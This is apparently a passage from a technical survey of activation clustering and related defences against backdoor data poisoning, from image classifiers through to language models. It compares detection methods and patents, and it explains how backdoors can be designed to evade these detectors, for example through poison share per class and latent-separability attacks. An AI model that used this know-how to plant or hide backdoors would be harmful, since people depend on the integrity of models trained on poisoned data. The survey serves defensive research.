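The "smaller" rule for picking out groups treats the smaller group in each class as poisonous, even if the class is clean. On the clean digits in the table above, this rule alone would have flagged between 30% and 47% of each class. The software can recheck suspect groups with exclusionary reclassification, the test that worked best in the paper, and relabel those that fail. It does this only if the user sets a threshold, and none is set by default.

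The repair functions continue training on the relabelled data for up to 50 passes by default, with a target backdoor success rate of 1%. The same module contains Baracaldo's provenance method, with and without a trusted set, and RONI.

TrojanVision's *training_filtering*, part of a separate software library, combines the two quick tests. By default, it flags a group only if the group makes up less than 35% of its class and the silhouette score meets a threshold of 0.1. Requiring both should reduce false alarms, but with the figures in the table, this rule would still miss the poisoned warning signs and flag the clean 7+ class.

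### Baracaldo's part in the patents

Baracaldo co-wrote the paper on activation clustering, but IBM's patent records do not name her as an inventor of the method. IBM applied for a patent on 7 August 2018. The application, *Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2020), names seven inventors, six of whom also wrote the paper. The patent granted under the same title (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2021) names the same seven. Baracaldo appears in it only because the patent examiner cited the paper and both of her provenance papers as earlier work.

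She is, however, named on three later patents about deciding whether a group is poisoned, as Nathalie Baracaldo Angel. Angel, Chen and Ludwig (2021) applied to patent the retraining test in September 2019, under the title *Detecting Backdoor Attacks Using Exclusionary Reclassification*. Patent Leaderboard's list of her patents, *Nathalie Baracaldo Angel*, dates the grant to December 2022.

*Automatically determining whether an activation cluster contains poisonous data* (2022) describes a test that was not in the paper and needs no retraining. The defender finds the median activations of the suspect group, of the whole class that shares its label, and of every other class. If the group's median is at least as close to another class's median as to that of its own class, the defender treats the group as poisoned. In the road-sign example, the suspect "speed limits" would probably lie closer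 to the stop signs. The test directly uses the team's observation that poisoned examples stay near their source class, which the group size and silhouette score tests do not use.

The patent *Automatically determining poisonous attacks on neural networks* (Angel, Chen and colleagues, 2023) combines the results of several such analyses into one decision about whether the training set is poisoned.

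A patent's inventors are only the people who contributed to the idea it claims, not everyone who helped with the research. Baracaldo could therefore be the paper's third author without being named on the 2018 application. The records suggest that her inventive contribution was mainly in judging the clusters after k-means had formed them.

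## How activation clustering held up and what came after it

Chen and colleagues presented activation clustering as the first method to find backdoor data without a trusted set, but another team published one at almost the same time. Brandon Tran, Jerry Li and Aleksander Madry posted their Spectral Signatures paper on 1 November 2018, and the activation clustering paper is dated 12 November. IBM had already released the code for activation clustering, so the method was public before either paper. The two teams probably worked independently.

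Later researchers have tended to credit Tran's team for early work on backdoor defences. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on these defences and named Spectral Signatures, the team's method, as one of the first two countermeasures. They concentrated on nine leading conferences, whereas activation clustering appeared at a workshop.

### How Spectral Signatures ranks examples

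Spectral Signatures starts from the same class-by-class activations as activation clustering. It gives every example an outlier score and removes those with the highest scores, whereas activation clustering divides each class into two groups.

To compute the scores, the defender finds the direction v in which the activations of a class vary most. If hᵢ is the activations of example i and h̄ is the class average, the score is

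sᵢ = ((hᵢ − h̄) · v)²

which is the squared distance from the average, measured along v. The method relies on poisoned examples having a trigger in common. As *SCRUB-FL* (2026) explains, the shared trigger makes their activations resemble each other more than those of clean examples, and this creates a direction in which the poison stands out.

Spectral Signatures only ranks examples, so the defender has to estimate how much of the data is poisoned to decide how many to remove. The version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox assumes 33% unless the user changes it. It also removes the highest-ranked examples from clean classes. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) ran both methods on unpoisoned images in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*. Spectral Signatures discarded 15% of the images, and activation clustering discarded none.

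The score also works only when poisoned examples are a minority of their class. Suppose a share ε of a class is poisoned, and the poisoned examples lie a distance d from the clean ones along v. The average then lies εd from the clean examples and (1 − ε)d from the poisoned ones. If ε is 10%, poisoned examples score about 81 times as high as clean ones. If ε is 50%, both are equally far from the average and the scores no longer separate them.

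### SCAn and SPECTRE

Two methods from 2021 also examined activations but used different statistics. Tang and colleagues designed SCAn for backdoors whose trigger works only on images from particular source classes. These backdoors produce less distinct activations. SCAn treats each example as a typical member of its class plus some variation, and assumes the variation follows the same pattern in every class. It then tests whether a class fits better as one group or as a mixture of two. Because the test compares a class with the others, ordinary variety within it is less likely to be mistaken for poison.

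SPECTRE, by Hayase and colleagues, deals with small amounts of poison. When a class contains little poison, the direction in which it varies most may reflect differences among clean examples, such as the angle of the photograph. SPECTRE estimates how the clean data vary, using statistics that a minority of bad examples cannot distort much, and rescales the activations so that ordinary variation is about equal in every direction. Unusual variation in any direction is then more likely to come from poison.

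Qi and colleagues compared these methods on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They used six published attacks, each with 150 poisoned images, or 0.3% of the 50,000 training images. SPECTRE removed at least 96% of the poison in every case, along with 0.2% of the clean images. On the source-specific attack, SCAn removed all the poison, while activation clustering removed 33%.

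### Too little poison for k-means

Activation clustering did poorly in most of that comparison. It removed all the images with a small patch as the trigger, as in the road-sign attack, but it also removed 7% of the clean images. It found none of the poison in two of the other attacks and about a third in the remaining three. These figures are averages over three runs, so a third could mean that it found nearly all the poison in one run and none in the other two.

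The poisoned images did have distinct activations. Their silhouette scores ranged from 0.26 to 0.47, well above the threshold of 0.10 to 0.15 that the IBM team had suggested. The weak point was probably k-means, which groups examples to minimise their distance from the group centres, whether or not that separates the poison.

A rough calculation shows why the amount matters. Separating a share ε of poison that lies a distance d from the clean data reduces the average squared distance to the centres by ε(1 − ε)d². If the clean activations follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ in their most variable direction, cutting them in half reduces it by about 0.64σ². K-means will therefore tend to isolate the poison only if

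ε(1 − ε)d² > 0.64σ²

For k-means to separate the poison from the clean data, d has to be more than about 2.2σ when 15% of the class is poisoned, and more than about 4.7σ when the figure is about 3%, as it was with the 150 images. Below these thresholds, k-means cuts the clean data roughly in half and leaves some poison on both sides. The groups then look like those of a clean class, so the tests that follow find nothing suspicious.

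This also explains why the original experiments were so favourable, since a moderate difference in activations is enough at the poison rates they used.

### Too much poison in one class

The most recent test shows that activation clustering can also fail when the poison rate is high. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (Tamang, 2026) used a small square as the trigger and trained five networks at each poison rate. On chest X-rays, activation clustering found at least 99.5% of the poison whether attackers had altered 1%, 5% or 10% of the training set. On CIFAR-10, it found 92% of the poison at a rate of 1% and 96% at 5%, but none at 10%, even though the backdoor worked on 97% of images with the trigger at that rate.

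Percentages of the whole dataset are misleading here because all the poison goes into one class. Each CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 training images. Poisoning 10% of the dataset adds 5,000 poisoned images to the target class, so half of that class is poison. Tamang's version never flags a group that makes up more than 35% of its class, a rule meant to prevent false alarms in clean classes. The X-ray data has only two classes, and at the same 10% rate, poisoned images made up 28% of the target class, which is below the limit.

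Tamang could not confirm that k-means had separated the CIFAR-10 poison before the rule suppressed it. Hou, Luo and colleagues (2024) provide some support that it had. In *FLARE*, they tested activation clustering against a similar patch attack on CIFAR-10, also at 10%, and it found 99.5% of the poison. They used a different network and implementation, so the comparison isn't exact, but the result suggests that the poison can remain distinct when it fills half the class.

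Spectral Signatures failed in the same experiment. Tamang measured it by the probability that a random poisoned image ranks above a random clean one, where 50% is no better than guessing. The probability fell from 93% to 81% and then to 55% as the poison rate rose. Tamang had no explanation for the drop, but the way the score is calculated may explain it. The poison's share of the target class rose from 9% to 33% and then to 50%, and at 50% clean and poisoned examples should score the same.

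Datasets with many classes reach that point much sooner. Abad and colleagues tested Spectral Signatures on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of 500 training images. After the defense, the average attack success rate was 41% with 0.5% poison, 64% with 1%, 80% with 5% and 95% with 20%. If all the poisoned images get the same label, 1% is enough to fill half the target class. Heavier poisoning also makes backdoors stronger in general, so the poison's share of the class can't fully explain these results, but defenders should consider that share rather than the share of the dataset.

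### Attacks that do not form a separate group

Hou and colleagues also varied the kind of attack while keeping the poison rate at 10%. The table gives some of their results for activation clustering.

| Dataset and attack | Poison found | Clean images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, patch, one target class | 99.54% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, faint picture blended into the image, one target class | 0.00% | 6.08% |
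| CIFAR-10, trigger added without changing labels | 0.00% | 7.40% |
| CIFAR-10, patch, each class relabelled as the next | 0.04% | 10.02% |
| CIFAR-10, patch, random false labels | 0.66% | 9.94% |
| CIFAR-10, no attack | – | 7.31% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, patch, one target class | 0.00% | 0.15% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, blended picture, one target class | 46.50% | 0.00% |

The method found more than 90% of the poison in six of the eight CIFAR-10 attacks with a single target class, so it still works against many of the attacks it was designed for. Its score of zero against the patch attack on Tiny-ImageNet probably has the same cause as the failures above. That dataset has 200 classes, so an attack that poisoned 10% of the training data and targeted one class would make that class about 95% poison, and the smaller group would be the clean one.

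Activation clustering assumes that poisoned examples resemble their source class, and this reasoning fails when an attack leaves the labels unchanged. If the attacker adds the trigger to genuine speed-limit signs, the activations have no other class to resemble. Exclusionary reclassification wouldn't help much either, because a new network would probably also classify these as speed-limit signs.

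The result for relabelling each class as the next is more surprising, because the IBM team had detected almost all the poison when it used the same scheme on handwritten digits. Hou and colleagues attribute this to the choice of layer. In their deeper network, patched and clean images were distinct in the early and middle layers but mixed in the later ones. Using only the last hidden layer had worked best on digits, but it evidently does not suit every network.

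Activation clustering also made the network less accurate in this attack. After it filtered the data, the retrained network's accuracy on clean images was 83%, compared with 93% without the defence, and the backdoor still worked 65% of the time. The defence flagged a tenth of the clean images and accuracy fell by ten points, which is consistent with deleting nearly all of one class out of ten.

FLARE, which Hou and colleagues proposed instead, also uses clustering but draws on all the layers. It takes the most unusual value from each set of features a layer computes, then drops layers from the end until the clean images form one stable group. It splits the whole dataset in two, without sorting by label first, and treats the more tightly packed group as poison. In Hou and colleagues' own tests on CIFAR-10, it found between 81% and 100% of the poison in 22 attacks and flagged at most 0.3% of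 the clean images. When they raised one threshold from 0.03 to 0.04, though, it flagged 34% of the clean images in one attack.

Activation clustering has also failed outside image recognition. In *PCAP-Backdoor* (2025), researchers planted a backdoor that made a neural network classify malicious internet traffic as harmless. The activations from the disguised traffic fell into several clusters instead of forming their own.

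### Attackers who plan for the defence

These attacks were hard for activation clustering but not designed to defeat it. The method relies on latent separability, the assumption that poisoned and clean examples have visibly different activations, and an attacker can deliberately design a backdoor that violates this assumption. Tan and Shokri first demonstrated this in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning* (2019). On CIFAR-10, activation clustering reduced an ordinary backdoor's success rate to 1.9%, but their backdoor still succeeded 96.2% of the time after the same defence, and Spectral Signatures did no better against it.

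However, their attacker controlled the training process, a case Chen and colleagues had excluded. The result matters to someone who downloads a finished model, but it doesn't refute the IBM team's original claim that they saw no obvious way for an attacker with access only to the data to get around their method.

Qi and colleagues designed two attacks that needed no control over training, and activation clustering removed none of the poison in either. In models retrained on the filtered data, the backdoors worked 76% and 97.5% of the time. SPECTRE, which had removed nearly all the poison in the six ordinary attacks, removed 7% in one of these two and none in the other.

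The attacks became easier to detect as the number of poisoned images approached 1,000, and some difference between clean and poisoned activations remained. The researchers could see this difference when they used the true labels to draw the best possible boundary between the two, but a defender doesn't have those labels.

The activation clustering entry in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox documentation now includes a warning to keep the limitations of defences in mind, with a link to the paper by Tan and Shokri. The entry for Spectral Signatures has no such warning, although the attack in that paper defeated both defences.

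### Defences that harm some groups

A detector that removes clean data may remove more of it from some subgroups than from others. In *Benchmarking the Effect of Poisoning Defenses on the Security and Bias*, Baracaldo, Eykholt and colleagues (2022) measured how several poisoning defences affected a model's treatment of different subgroups, as well as its resistance to poison. They found that many of the defences made models more secure but less fair, and recommended that standard evaluations include such a fairness measure. The 2022 paper describes the measure as new, while the 2023 version, which has the same title, describes it as an adaptation of a fairness metric.

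Filtering could cause this because rare but genuine examples can look as unusual to a detector as poisoned ones. For instance, if a medical dataset has few scans of children, their activations may form a small group within a diagnosis, and a rule that discards small groups would remove them. The model would then do worse on children, though its average accuracy would hardly change.

The false alarms in Tamang's experiment may have a similar cause. On unpoisoned CIFAR-10 images, activation clustering flagged nothing in three of the five runs but about 3% of the images in the other two. Tamang suggested that some networks had learned to distinguish natural subtypes within a class and k-means had separated them.

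### Language models have no classes to split

Activation clustering worked on film reviews because the network sorted them into only two classes, positive and negative. A language model that writes text has no comparable set of labels. It chooses each word fragment from a vocabulary of many thousands, and two good answers to the same question may share few words. The defender therefore can't group examples by class before running k-means, and clustering the whole dataset would probably separate subjects, languages or tasks before it separated poison. Exclusionary reclassification also needs labels, because it counts how many examples keep theirs.

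In 2023 and 2024, Baracaldo, Shuli Jiang and other colleagues studied attacks that poison text-generating models during fine-tuning. Even measuring an attack's success is harder with these models than with a classifier, because a poisoned answer can be partly wrong, and the error can be worded in many ways.

In dilution experiments, Clarke and colleagues found that networks learned some backdoors only when clean examples were mixed in. This also complicates activation-based detection, which needs a network that has learned the backdoor, so the defender may have to train on the full mixture of data instead of a suspect batch. That takes more computation.

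Spectral Signatures has been easier to adapt to models that process computer code. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) found that the method's usual settings were not the best in more than two thirds of attack scenarios. Scoring examples along more than ten directions suited low poison rates, while three or fewer worked better at high rates. A defender who doesn't know the poison rate can't easily choose the right number. The study describes activation clustering as an alternative but tests only Spectral Signatures.

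Other defences for language models do not use activations. *SpecGuard* (2026) builds on a common method for speeding up text generation, in which a small draft model proposes the next few word fragments and a larger model accepts or rejects them. If a trigger activates a backdoor in the large model, its output shifts towards the attacker's answer while the clean draft model continues normally, so the large model rejects more of the proposals.

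In tests on four backdoors, the share of the draft model's proposals that were accepted fell by 45 to 51 percentage points when the trigger was present. At a setting that caught 95% of triggered prompts, the method also flagged 3% to 10% of ordinary ones. It is closer to exclusionary reclassification than to clustering because, like reclassification, it checks for disagreement with a model that hasn't learned the backdoor. It depends on the draft model being clean. It catches triggered prompts when someone uses the model, but doesn't identify the poisoned training examples.
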